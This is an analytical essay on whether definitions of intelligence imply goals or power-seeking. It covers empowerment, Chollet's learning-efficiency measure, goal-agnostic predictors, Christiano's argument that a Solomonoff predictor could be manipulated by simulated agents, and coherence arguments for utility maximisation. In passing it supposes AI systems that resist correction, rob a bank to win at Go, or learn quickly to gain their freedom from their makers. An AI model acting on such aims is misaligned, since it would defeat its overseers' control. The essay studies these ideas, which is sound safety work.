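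The definition also confuses ability with motivation. Suppose an AI assistant knows how to build a business empire but has no wish to, and answers letters instead. It gets a low score because it gains few resources, although it may be as able as any tycoon. If a user then tells it to make a fortune and it succeeds, its score rises, but the fortune was the user's goal. A high score is good evidence that a system will gain power in the conditions of the test, but we can't infer from it whether the system wants power or what it would do with it.

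Another objection, from a commenter on Taylor's post, is that Omohundro's drives make sense only when an agent acts repeatedly, because energy acquired on one turn is useful on a later one. An agent that answers a single mathematics question has no later turn, yet answering well can take a great deal of intelligence. Taylor replied that important achievements such as inventing new technology usually take many steps, and that the aim was to model the kind of AI that poses a risk. Taylor also noted that scoring single answers by accuracy would count a system that deliberately answers wrongly as stupid. That is true, but it shows only that accuracy is a flawed measure too. Taylor's definition seems better suited to estimating how much influence an agent is likely to gain than to measuring intelligence in general.

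### Empowerment

Two older proposals give formulas for something close to what Taylor describes. Both concern the range of futures open to an agent, and neither includes a goal.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce the first with a question: is it better to own a corkscrew or not? Most people say yes, even if they have no bottle to open, because they like to be prepared. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005, puts a number on this preparedness. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what the agent will later sense:

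Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; later sensations)

Here I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. In a deterministic world, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

Klyubin and colleagues first tested empowerment in a maze, where an agent can move one square in any of four directions or stay put. In the open, it can be on any of five squares after one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it has three options and about 1.6 bits, and at the end of a corridor it has two options and 1 bit. If walls surround it, its empowerment is zero, which Salge and colleagues treat as equivalent to death. Looking two steps ahead, the agent in the open can reach 13 squares, which gives about 3.7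 bits. Having many possible futures gives the agent empowerment only if its actions affect which one occurs. If a fault sent it to a random square whatever it did, its empowerment would be zero.

Salge and colleagues hypothesise that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. They don't regard the evidence as conclusive. They also mention a drawback for engineers, which is that an empowerment maximiser won't go to the state somebody wants if that state isn't highly empowered. For example, it would avoid the end of a corridor even if the prize were there.

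Empowerment describes an agent's situation, including its body and senses, rather than its intelligence. It assumes that the agent could use its actions in the most informative way. Two agents with the same body and senses, on the same square of the maze, therefore have the same empowerment even if one is much more intelligent. To measure their intelligence, we would have to test how well each finds its way to squares with higher empowerment.

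Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, also show that someone can have high empowerment through influence over things that don't matter to them. Suppose a tenant cares only about whether the heating is on. A panel with one heating switch gives the tenant 1 bit of empowerment, while a panel with ten switches for coloured lamps, and none for the heating, gives 10 bits. A robot choosing between these panels to maximise the tenant's empowerment would install the lamp panel, leaving the tenant unable to control the heating.

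Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with a measure that does refer to goals. It takes the probability that a person would achieve each goal they might have, if they tried, and combines these probabilities into one number. They prove that a high score on this measure guarantees a certain amount of empowerment, but that high empowerment guarantees nothing about achieving goals. Even in simulated environments that ruled out cases like the lamps, the two measures agreed on the best state only about half the time. So a measure of useful means probably has to refer to goals in some way, since means are useful only for some end.

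### Causal entropic forces

The second proposal comes from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, consider all the paths that a system might follow between now and some future time, called the horizon. They measure how varied these paths are by their entropy:

Path entropy = −(a constant) × the sum, over all possible paths, of each path's probability times the logarithm of that probability

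If the system is certain to follow one path, the entropy is zero. With a constant of 1 and logarithms in base 2, eight equally likely paths give an entropy of 3. Wissner-Gross and Freer then define a force that pushes the system in whichever direction increases this entropy fastest:

Force = strength × the rate at which path entropy rises as the system's present position changes

Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force on some simple mechanical systems. A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls. A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced. They explain that an upright pole can easily reach any other angle, so the upright position leaves the most futures open. In a third simulation, a disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it, which freed another disc inside. In the fourth, two discs pulled on a string together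 and brought an object within reach. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare these results to tool use and cooperation in animals. Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that the system works out its own objective without anyone specifying a goal.

Wissner-Gross and Freer did not program the simulated cart to balance the pole, but they did program it to move towards more varied futures. Their simulations illustrate what such a rule can produce, but they don't show that intelligent systems in general follow it.

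Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, doubts that the force explains even the simpler simulations. If time advances in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropy that chance adds at each step. In these simulations the random disturbances are equally strong everywhere, so the total is the same wherever the system starts, and the force is zero. Walls could change this if they absorbed the particle, but Wissner-Gross and Freer describe collisions in which it bounces off. Kappen allows that hidden variables might save the explanation for the tool and cooperation puzzles, but not for the particle or the pole. If time is continuous, the entropy becomes infinite, and the only remedy Kappen offers is to measure it relative to some reference motion, which the original paper doesn't specify.

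The criticism hasn't ended interest in the idea. *Entropically Driven Agents* (2025) describes agents that estimate the path entropy around them and move towards higher values. But path entropy has a further weakness as a measure of useful means, because it counts futures that the system can't choose between. A leaf in a storm has high path entropy because many futures are possible for it, even though it has no control over which one it gets and so has zero empowerment.

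### Does a top scorer want power for its own sake?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect empowerment to Legg and Hutter's measure. They conclude that the most intelligent possible agents seek power for its own sake, as well as for the rewards it brings. If so, a definition of intelligence that doesn't include power would still imply power-seeking.

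Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, an agent that Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*. AIXI plans by searching through every possible future. Self-AIXI replaces most of this search with predictions of its own behaviour. It treats many policies as hypotheses about how it acts, and raises the weights of those that predicted its latest action well. It then chooses the action that would earn the most reward if it afterwards behaved as its self-model predicts. A chess player could do something similar by choosing the best move given how they usually play, without working out the perfect continuation. Each improvement becomes part of the agent's record, so its self-model then predicts better actions. Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's under a condition that they expect to hold. If it does, Self-AIXI gets the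 highest possible universal intelligence score in the limit.

Hayashi and Takahashi add a term to the rule by which Self-AIXI chooses actions. The term compares how likely the optimal policy is to take an action with how likely the self-model considers it. Averaged over the optimal policy's actions, it measures the mismatch between the two policies, and it falls to zero when they agree. They then show that the same mismatch appears in a formula for variational empowerment, which is an estimate of empowerment:

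Variational empowerment = empowerment − mismatch

As the agent learns, the mismatch shrinks and the estimate rises. Hayashi and Takahashi infer that an agent that learns to act optimally is also maximising its empowerment. They give the example of an agent choosing between two regions that offer the same short-term reward. They say an agent that seeks only reward might be indifferent, while one that seeks empowerment prefers the region where it has more control. *Universal AI Maximizes Variational Empowerment*, a blog post that summarises the paper, makes the stronger claim that agents like AIXI show such behaviour "unavoidably".

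The intelligence measure doesn't support this conclusion. Hayashi and Takahashi describe the mismatch term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but Catt and colleagues define the agent without that term and still prove that the agent reaches the top score. Hayashi and Takahashi also say that setting the term's weight to zero recovers the original agent. They add in an appendix that when the optimal policy always picks a single action, the term may be the same for every action and so not affect the agent's choice.

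Even where the added term has an effect, it doesn't give the agent a reason to seek power. Suppose the agent is in a room where it can bring about two different futures, so its empowerment is 1 bit. If the mismatch is 0.6 bits, the formula gives an estimate of 0.4 bits. Once the agent has learned to predict the optimal policy perfectly, the estimate rises to 1 bit. The estimate is now more accurate, but the agent can still bring about only the same two futures. To make it move to a room with four futures, a designer would have to reward it for empowerment itself, which the mismatch term doesn't do.

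The example of the two regions has a similar gap. AIXI considers all future reward, so it will prefer the region with more control if it expects that control to bring more reward later. This is the instrumental reason for seeking control that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. If control would never bring more reward, Legg and Hutter's formula gives AIXI no reason to prefer it. An engineer could build an agent that values control for its own sake by adding an empowerment bonus to its reward. But the agent's universal intelligence score would fall wherever the bonus led it to give up expected reward from the environment for extra control.

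## The view that intelligence is efficient learning and implies no goals

Legg and Hutter's measure depends on how much reward an agent earns, and Taylor's depends on how much power it gains. Both measure results, which can come from knowledge the designers built in or from a vast amount of practice. Chollet argues that developers can produce any level of skill at a task in these ways without making the system better at handling anything new. His measure therefore compares the skill a system reaches with the knowledge and experience it needed to reach it.

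### Tasks and skill programs

Suppose a fruit packer wants a machine that sorts photographs of apples into "sell" and "discard". In Chollet's terms, the sorting job is a task and each photograph is a situation. The task has a rule for generating situations and a scoring function, which gives each response a number and may also provide feedback. The task also has an internal state that responses can change. That state matters more in a game such as chess, where each move alters the board.

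The intelligent system writes a skill program that does the sorting, taking a photograph and returning an answer. In Chollet's example of a neural network that plays a game, the training algorithm is the intelligent system and the trained network is the skill program. Because intelligence is a property of the process that produces a program, the results of Stockfish and WorstFish would measure only the two programs' skill, not how efficiently anything learned to play.

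Training repeats one cycle many times. The system writes a skill program before it receives the next photograph. The program answers, the scoring function scores the answer and returns feedback, and the system updates itself. The feedback may reveal all, part or none of the score. When training ends, the system writes a final program, which sorts new photographs without further help in the evaluation phase. The program's skill is its average total score over all the evaluations it might face. The evaluator chooses how much skill is enough to solve the task.

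Chollet warns against picturing the evaluation phase as a school exam, because a child keeps thinking and learning during one. Freezing the program is only a way to measure what the system had learned by that point.

### Difficulty, priors and experience

The measure uses three quantities, each a share of the Kolmogorov complexity of the task's solution. The solution is the shortest program that reaches the required skill in evaluation. Chollet writes H(A | B) for the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B as input. This length is close to zero if B already contains everything in A.

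Generalisation difficulty = H(solution | training solution, initial system) / H(solution)

The training solution is the shortest program that would have earned the best possible score during training. If it also works in evaluation, the difficulty is zero. Chollet describes the difficulty ratio as the share of the solution that the training solution and the initial system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.

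One of Chollet's examples shows how the simplest rule can fail. A learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true). The very short rule "true if above zero" fits both but mislabels the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the true point and 0.65 away from the false one. Chollet concludes that being prepared for an uncertain future takes extra information. However, the example doesn't show that longer programs usually generalise better, since the short rule would have been right if −0.1 had been false.

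Priors = [H(solution) − H(solution | initial system)] / H(solution)

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Irrelevant knowledge hardly counts, so an apple sorter that starts with a lot of information about opera has almost the same priors as one without it.

Experience = the sum, over all training steps, of [H(solution | system) − H(solution | system, new data)] / H(solution)

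Each step adds to a system's experience only the relevant information that is still new to the system. Noise and fully absorbed lessons add nothing. A slow learner accumulates more experience than a fast one from the same repeated lesson, because part of the lesson is still new to it at each repetition.

Suppose the shortest solution to the apple task is 1,000 bits long. Two systems start with the same knowledge, which accounts for 200 of those bits, so both have priors of 0.2. Adding the training solution still leaves 600 bits unexplained, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The lessons contain 300 bits of relevant information. The first system absorbs them all at once, so its experience is 0.3. The second absorbs only half of what it has left to learn each time. It receives 300 relevant bits, then 150, then 75, and so on, so its experience approaches 600 bits, or 0.6.

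To compare the systems, Chollet divides difficulty by the sum of priors and experience. The fast learner gets 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2, and the slow learner gets 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75. Both may end up with equally good sorting programs. (Priors and experience don't have to add up to 1, because a system may solve the task with a program other than the shortest one.)

The full formula is

Intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of value × required skill × Σ [probability × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

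The scope is the set of tasks on which the evaluator wants to compare systems. The sum covers every course of training that leads the system to the required skill, each weighted by its probability. The example set the value, the required skill and the probability of success each to 1. If the fast learner succeeded only half the time, its score would fall to 0.6, below that of the slower but reliable system. A machine with the whole solution built in would score zero, however well it sorted, because nothing would remain unexplained.

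Nobody can compute this score exactly, for the same reason that nobody can compute universal intelligence. The choice of universal computer matters here too, since it can change a solution's length by a few hundred bits, which is a large difference for a solution of 1,000 bits. Chollet's practical substitute is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has about three example pairs of input and output grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and build the output for a new input. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice helps less than it does in chess.

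### Where the goal sits

The formula has no term for what the system wants. The goal of the apple task is part of the task's scoring function. The evaluator decides how much each task matters, and Chollet says this choice is subjective. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that have no place in human life. For this reason, Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all intelligence on one absolute scale.

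Suppose the packer now swaps the two labels, so that "sell" means rotten. The scoring function then rewards the answers it used to penalize, but any solution to the old task solves the new one with an added instruction to reverse the answer. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the shortest solution changes from 1,000 bits to at most 1,010, and the three ratios stay almost the same. An efficient learner is therefore about as efficient as before, but a program already trained on the old labels would drop from the top of the ranking to the bottom, as Stockfish would in a contest to lose.

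The measure also doesn't require a goal that lasts from one task to the next. In the basic version, the system starts each task with only its built-in knowledge. It can get a high average score even if one task's scoring function is the opposite of another's, and it gets no extra credit for having coherent goals across tasks.

Reversing a goal is sometimes harder than swapping labels. Chollet reports that people are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points. When asked to find the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. People's efficiency can therefore depend on the goal, but the likely reason is that human vision evolved for finding short routes. The formula partly allows for this by counting built-in knowledge as priors.

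The measure does need Chollet's assumption that the system's "goal" is to write high-skill programs. He doesn't attempt to model "why the [intelligent system] should pursue this goal". A third system might understand the apple lessons as quickly as the fast learner but not care about the feedback, and write programs that sort apples by how pretty they are. It would never reach the required skill, so the sum would be empty and the system would score zero. Like the other two measures, this one doesn't distinguish a system that can't do the task from one that doesn't care about it.

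But this assumption is weak. An ordinary training algorithm satisfies it by adjusting a network's parameters in whatever direction improves the score, and we don't need to suppose that the algorithm wants anything. The aim also changes whenever the scoring function does. A high score therefore shows that a system responds to feedback, but not whether it has any further goals. A system that learned quickly in order to impress its makers and gain its freedom would score as well as one that learned equally quickly without any further goals, so "goal-agnostic" describes the measure better than "goal-free".

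Learning and motivation may be more closely connected when nobody supplies the lessons. Chollet remarks that children learn many things, often out of curiosity, that don't affect their present decisions. A ten-year-old who had learned only the simplest way to get sweets would be badly prepared for later life. ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark that gives test-takers no instructions, is more directly relevant to this connection.

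### Intelligence without a standard of success

Chollet's measure still contains the tester's goal. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a measure that drops even this:

Intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) / description length

The description length is the number of bits needed to specify the system, including its program and stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't shorten the description of the other.

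Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of 100 products, at about 7 bits each, takes 700 bits and has a density of about 0.01. A larger table covers more cases but has a lower density, because its length grows much faster than the logarithm of the number of outputs. The method taught in schools needs only the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits, so its length stays at about 800 bits however large the numbers get.

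| System | Description length | Pairs of numbers covered | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 table | 700 bits | 100 | 0.0095 |
| 100 × 100 table | 70,000 bits | 10,000 | 0.00019 |
| School method, two-digit numbers | 800 bits | 10,000 | 0.017 |
| School method, 100-digit numbers | 800 bits | 10²⁰⁰ | 0.83 |

(Choi gives 0.00005 for the larger table, but the formula yields 0.00019.) Choi says a system "knows" a subject if its density rises without limit as the subject grows, and merely memorises it if the density falls towards zero.

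The same calculation applies to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that converses by looking up a stored reply to every possible conversation. For conversations of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, it would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each. Its density would be roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ even if its replies were fluent.

Choi replies to the objection that intelligence requires goals by saying that the measure captures the capacity that makes achieving goals possible, "without requiring goals to be specified". Choi's account of how such systems work does include a check on whether the system has reached its goal. But this is only a rule for stopping, like the one a person follows when working out 3 × 4 by repeated addition and stopping when a counter reaches 4.

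The measure doesn't refer to correctness either. Choi calls a system that generalises widely but gives wrong answers poorly calibrated rather than unintelligent. Stockfish and WorstFish would therefore get nearly the same score, which seems right. But a program that repeats whatever the user types would, if it takes 50 bits, have a density of about 0.27 for two two-digit numbers, some sixteen times that of the school method. Few people would call it more intelligent. To exclude it, an evaluator has to specify which outputs are right, and this brings back the tester's goal, though not the system's own.

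### Learning, prediction and benefit

*On the universal definition of intelligence* raises a different problem for defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Suppose one student learns 90% of a subject quickly and then slows down, while another starts slowly but learns the last 10% faster. The paper asks which is more intelligent. Under Chollet's formula, the result may depend on the skill level the evaluator requires, with the first student scoring higher at 90% and the second at 99%. The paper also objects that Chollet's definition presupposes unlimited data and prior knowledge. This seems to be a misreading, since his formula gives a lower score to a system that relies on either.

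The paper takes prediction as its starting point but argues that intelligence also requires the ability to benefit from one's predictions. Two people may both correctly predict rain, but only the one who takes an umbrella stays dry. If prediction were enough, a weather forecasting system would be intelligent, and the paper says most people don't regard it as such. Benefiting from predictions involves thinking of possible actions and judging how good the resulting states would be, so an intelligent system must have some motivation. The benefit can go to others, as when a parent works hard for the family.

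On this definition, every intelligent system has preferences of some kind, but only because the definition requires them. The paper gives no reason to think that a better forecaster will come to care about the weather. If a farmer uses a perfect forecast to choose a planting day, the goal is the farmer's. The umbrella example can also support the opposite conclusion, because the person who left the umbrella at home may enjoy the rain. The two people would then differ in taste and might be equally intelligent.

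### Can an intelligent system reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon think that the usual argument for AI catastrophe confuses instrumental intelligence with general intelligence. They say that only general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a problem and ask whether it is the right one. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

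Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary, vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In stories about AI risk, such a system reasons like Omohundro's chess robot, and may even work out that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. To do this, it has to think about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't then also consider that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can't think beyond the game, they argue, it is no threat to humanity as a whole, though they acknowledge that badly designed or badly used systems could still do very serious damage. If it can, they see no reason why it couldn't also revise its goals.

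Häggström replies that the system could consider the idea that something matters more than winning at Go and reject it. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence includes avoiding false beliefs. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the belief that something matters more than winning is also false. A system that wonders whether to change its goal needs a standard for comparing goals. Its only standard is its present goal, so it will usually decide to keep it.

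There are exceptions. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless a paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers it 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser then changes its goal for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström also leaves some questions open in case there are objective moral truths, since a phrase like "matters more" might then have a meaning that doesn't depend on the system's goal.

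Häggström's reply works if the system already has a fixed final goal. Defining intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency gives no reason to assume that it has one. An efficient learner could become as good at assessing moral arguments as any philosopher, if a scoring function rewarded it for doing so. It wouldn't follow that the learner would act on its conclusions, as Müller and Cannon suggest a general intelligence might, or that it had some other goal to defend against them.

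### Predictors with no goals in the world

Porby, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, thinks people could build very capable systems of this kind. In an *FAQ* on the subject, porby calls a system "goal agnostic" if it meets two conditions. First, it has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, so any utility function that describes it well concerns only how it turns inputs into outputs. Second, in a random sample of its behaviour, it has a negligible chance of acting as a dangerous optimiser that resists correction.

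To show why both conditions matter, porby imagines a machine with a switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The machine has no unconditional preferences, since everything it does depends on the switch, but it is still dangerous. A large language model predicts how a text will continue, so the text it has received so far also acts as a kind of switch. But porby compares this text to a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which produces the harmful behavior. Most texts lead the model to continue in some ordinary way.

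Such a model can still play chess. Given the record of a game between strong players, a good enough predictor will continue it with strong moves. The player it imitates has preferences about the board, but porby argues that the predictor doesn't acquire them, just as it doesn't acquire the loser's preferences. One benefit would be that the predictor has no goal that gives it a reason to hide its inner workings from researchers.

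In the comments on the *FAQ*, porby accepts that an ideal predictor maximises a utility function, but argues that this function concerns only the predictor's outputs and gives it no reason to change anything else. porby also accepts that an agent created by prompting the predictor will almost certainly have goals. A commenter adds that a system might be superhuman at inventing technology yet not care enough to check the consequences, and so cause a disaster that no part of it aimed for. porby agrees, but classes this as accidental misuse by people.

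The argument is plausible for systems that learn only by predicting a wide variety of text. It is weaker for models that developers then train with rewards for completing long tasks, because this training selects for the results a model achieves as well as for its predictions. Even for pure predictors, porby gives only about a 70% probability that people can safely get strongly superhuman abilities from such designs.

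### Goal-directed reasoners inside a predictor

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that even a perfect predictor's output may be influenced by other agents to serve their goals. The predictor in his argument uses the universal prior, also known as the Solomonoff prior, and so treats every program as a possible explanation of its data. Some short programs describe whole universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which restates the argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a few simple rules can produce complicated patterns. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these universes. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using the universal prior to make important decisions, they would have a motive to influence its predictions. They could make their universe produce data that matched the predictor's observations until a crucial moment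 and then deviated in a way that suited them.

Whether this would work depends on the lengths of the programs. Suppose the predictor receives data from a camera. The honest explanation needs 200 bits for the laws of physics and 300 bits to say where in the universe the camera is, or 500 in total. A rival explanation needs 200 bits for another universe and 50 bits to say where in it to read the output. Suppose also that the inhabitants of that universe control these places, and that one in 2¹⁰⁰ of them carries an imitation of this camera's data. This adds the equivalent of 100 bits, for a total of 350. The rival would then start with 2¹⁵⁰ times the weight of the honest explanation, and both would predict the same data until the crucial moment. If only one place in 2³⁰⁰ carried the imitation, the rival's total would be 550 bits, and the honest explanation would have 2⁵⁰ times its weight.

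*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* is part of a debate about these numbers. The inhabitants would have to guess which parts of their universe a program might read as output, and which of many possible predictors to target. Critics reply to Christiano that such guesses would be no better than chance, so explanations that don't try to manipulate the predictions would keep most of the weight. Defenders answer that the inhabitants could narrow their targets by working out which kinds of civilisation use the universal prior and concentrating on the predictions most valuable to corrupt. Nobody knows how to calculate the numbers that would settle the debate.

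A second reply is that a predictor's bad hypotheses are eventually exposed, unlike those of AIXI with a dogmatic prior, so a hypothesis that imitates a good one will soon lose weight once it deviates. But a single mistake may do serious harm if it concerns, say, whether to launch a missile.

The argument is also weaker against any predictor that people could build. No real system can run every program, and simulating a universe until civilisations appear would take far more computation than any developer has. Some people think a very capable AI could still reach the same result by abstract reasoning, if it concluded that it was probably inside someone else's simulation and adjusted its predictions to fit. To do that, it would have to give a speculative argument a lot of weight, and a developer who trained it on ordinary data would have many chances to notice the resulting errors.

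## Must a capable agent have consistent preferences?

Even if a definition of intelligence doesn't mention goals, there may be a separate reason to expect capable systems to have them. An agent with inconsistent preferences can end up giving away things it wants for nothing, which a capable agent should be good at avoiding. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives the best-known version of this argument. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, then in some situations the agent will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have left it better off in some respect it cares about and worse off in none. A very capable agent would presumably avoid dominated strategies, so its choices would fit some utility function and it would act as if it were maximising expected utility.

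### How inconsistency leads to sure losses

Suppose the agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea has a cup of tea and will pay a cent to swap any drink for one it prefers. A trader offers it juice for the tea, then coffee for the juice, then tea for the coffee. The agent accepts each time and ends up with tea again, three cents poorer. After a thousand rounds it has lost $30, and it could have kept the tea and the money by refusing every offer. Philosophers call such a series of offers a money pump. Yudkowsky adds that the money can stand for anything the agent would rather keep, such as the time it spends making the swaps.

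Inconsistent exchange rates have the same effect. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends up with five apples and one orange, having lost three apples and gained nothing. If she had consistently valued an orange at three apples, she would have refused to trade four apples for each orange.

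The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child but refuses to spend $10,000 on hygiene training that would save 100 people. He could have saved far more people by doing the reverse. To avoid such mistakes, he has to trade money for lives at a roughly consistent rate, even if he finds the idea of a price on life offensive. This means only that an observer could describe his choices with such a price, not that he must have one in mind.

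Beliefs can be inconsistent too. Someone who thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails will overvalue a bet that pays 0.8 apples either way. They will value it at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, pay one apple for it, and be certain to lose 0.2 apples.

### The four axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit the expected-utility rule if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The axioms concern gambles, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with only one possible result.

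- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y, as long as the other 50% is the same in both cases. The same holds for any other probability above zero.
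- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and some other mixture is worse. Nothing is so good or so bad that the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else.

The tea drinker violates transitivity. Yudkowsky illustrates independence with a version of the Allais paradox, an experiment in which many people's choices violate that axiom. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and $1 million has a utility of 1, the first preference implies that the utility of $5 million is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and the second implies that it is above 0.5/0.45, which is the same number.

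Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump. A switch has two positions, A for a certain $1 million and B for a 90% chance of $5 million. It starts at A. A coin toss will decide whether the player gets what the switch selects or nothing. Before the toss, A amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million and B to a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a cent to move the switch to B. If they win the toss, A means a certain $1 million, so they pay another cent to move the switch back to A, where it started, and are two cents poorer than if they had left it alone. If they lose the toss, they have wasted one cent.

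A player could avoid this pump without satisfying the axiom by moving the switch to B and resolving to leave it there. But they would then have to turn down the certain million at a moment when they prefer it.

Yudkowsky presents these cases as illustrations rather than proofs, and names the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem as the real argument. Yudkowsky also concedes that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But people probably wouldn't notice the remaining mistakes of an agent much more intelligent than they are, so it would still look like a utility maximiser to them.

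### The triviality objection

The AI researcher Rohin Shah objects that this conclusion is empty, because any behaviour fits some utility function. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) illustrates the objection with a creature that only twitches on the ground.

Suppose a random number generator picks each of a robot's twitches. Like a stone, the robot perfectly maximises a utility function that favours exactly what it does. This utility function applies to whole histories, meaning everything that happens from beginning to end, and not just to the world's final state.

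Allowing preferences over histories also makes it harder to say when someone has fallen for a money pump. In Grace's example, a traveller pays an airline to fly to Paris and then pays it again to fly home. The traveller ends up back home with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited anyone, because the traveller wanted the trip. The tea drinker might likewise enjoy swapping drinks. We can call the three cents a loss only if we already know something about the agent's preferences.

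If even the twitching robot maximises expected utility, we can't infer whether an AI system will gather resources or resist being switched off just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. The obvious fix is to restrict the kind of utility function. If only the agent's final drink and final amount of money count, the tea drinker has clearly made a mistake. But this assumes that the agent cares about such outcomes, which is a large part of what the argument was supposed to establish. The restriction can also be too strict, since counting only the traveller's final location and bank balance would make every holiday irrational.

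In a comment on Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Shah writes that nobody can argue for AI risk from coherence theorems alone, but that there are plausible separate arguments that AI systems will be goal-directed. For example, developers often reward a system for the results it achieves, and a system that keeps cycling through the same options will usually achieve less. This may be a good argument, but it depends on what training produces, not on the mathematics of consistent choice.

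*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that every object maximises some utility function, but argues that we should ask whether modelling it that way is a good idea. If it is, the object's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever uses the model. The twitching robot fails this test, because its utility function has to list every twitch and so can't predict the next one. Formal measures of goal-directedness rely on the same idea.

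### Consistency as a pressure

Grace argues that consistency can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits everything an agent did, but the agent's real preferences may still conflict, which gives it a reason to change.

Grace imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happily chatting. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither is giving way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

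In a more realistic example, an AI assistant offers $5 a week for a gym membership, agrees to pay $7 for a version that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than it first offered, and gets nothing extra because it can't attend the morning classes. The assistant may like agreeing to things. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and also to save money, and it weighs these aims differently each time, it is failing by its own standards. The assistant or its developers could correct the problem, or customers could switch to a more consistent assistant.

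Such corrections could in principle make the assistant consistent by making it want a strange sequence of purchases for its own sake, but Grace considers this unlikely. If an agent sometimes trades ten blue balls for a red one and sometimes fifteen, the natural correction is to settle on a rate of about twelve. It would be odd for it to develop an unrelated desire instead, such as riding a dolphin. The corrected agent wants much the same things as before but pursues them more effectively because it wastes less. Grace compares an inconsistent agent to a company that rotates through three chief executives with different plans, who each undo some of the others' work.

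Grace presents these claims as guesses and doesn't estimate how strong the pressure is. This pressure has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, as the Allais paradox shows. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the arguments apply only to systems with preferences that their own choices might thwart, so some systems may be under no pressure at all. Grace also mentions an agent that always values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and at ten on other days. Like Parfit's man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays, it has unusual tastes, but its preferences about balls don't conflict, so it has no internal reason to change. Its owner might still want to change it, because if the owner refuses to trade thirteen blue balls for a red one and the agent then trades fifteen because it is Tuesday, together they have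 wasted two blue balls.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley raises a different objection, which applies even to agents that care only about outcomes. He argues that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem connects utility functions to the four axioms and does not concern exploitation. Arguments like the one about the 60% and 70% coin involve sure losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. Wald's complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

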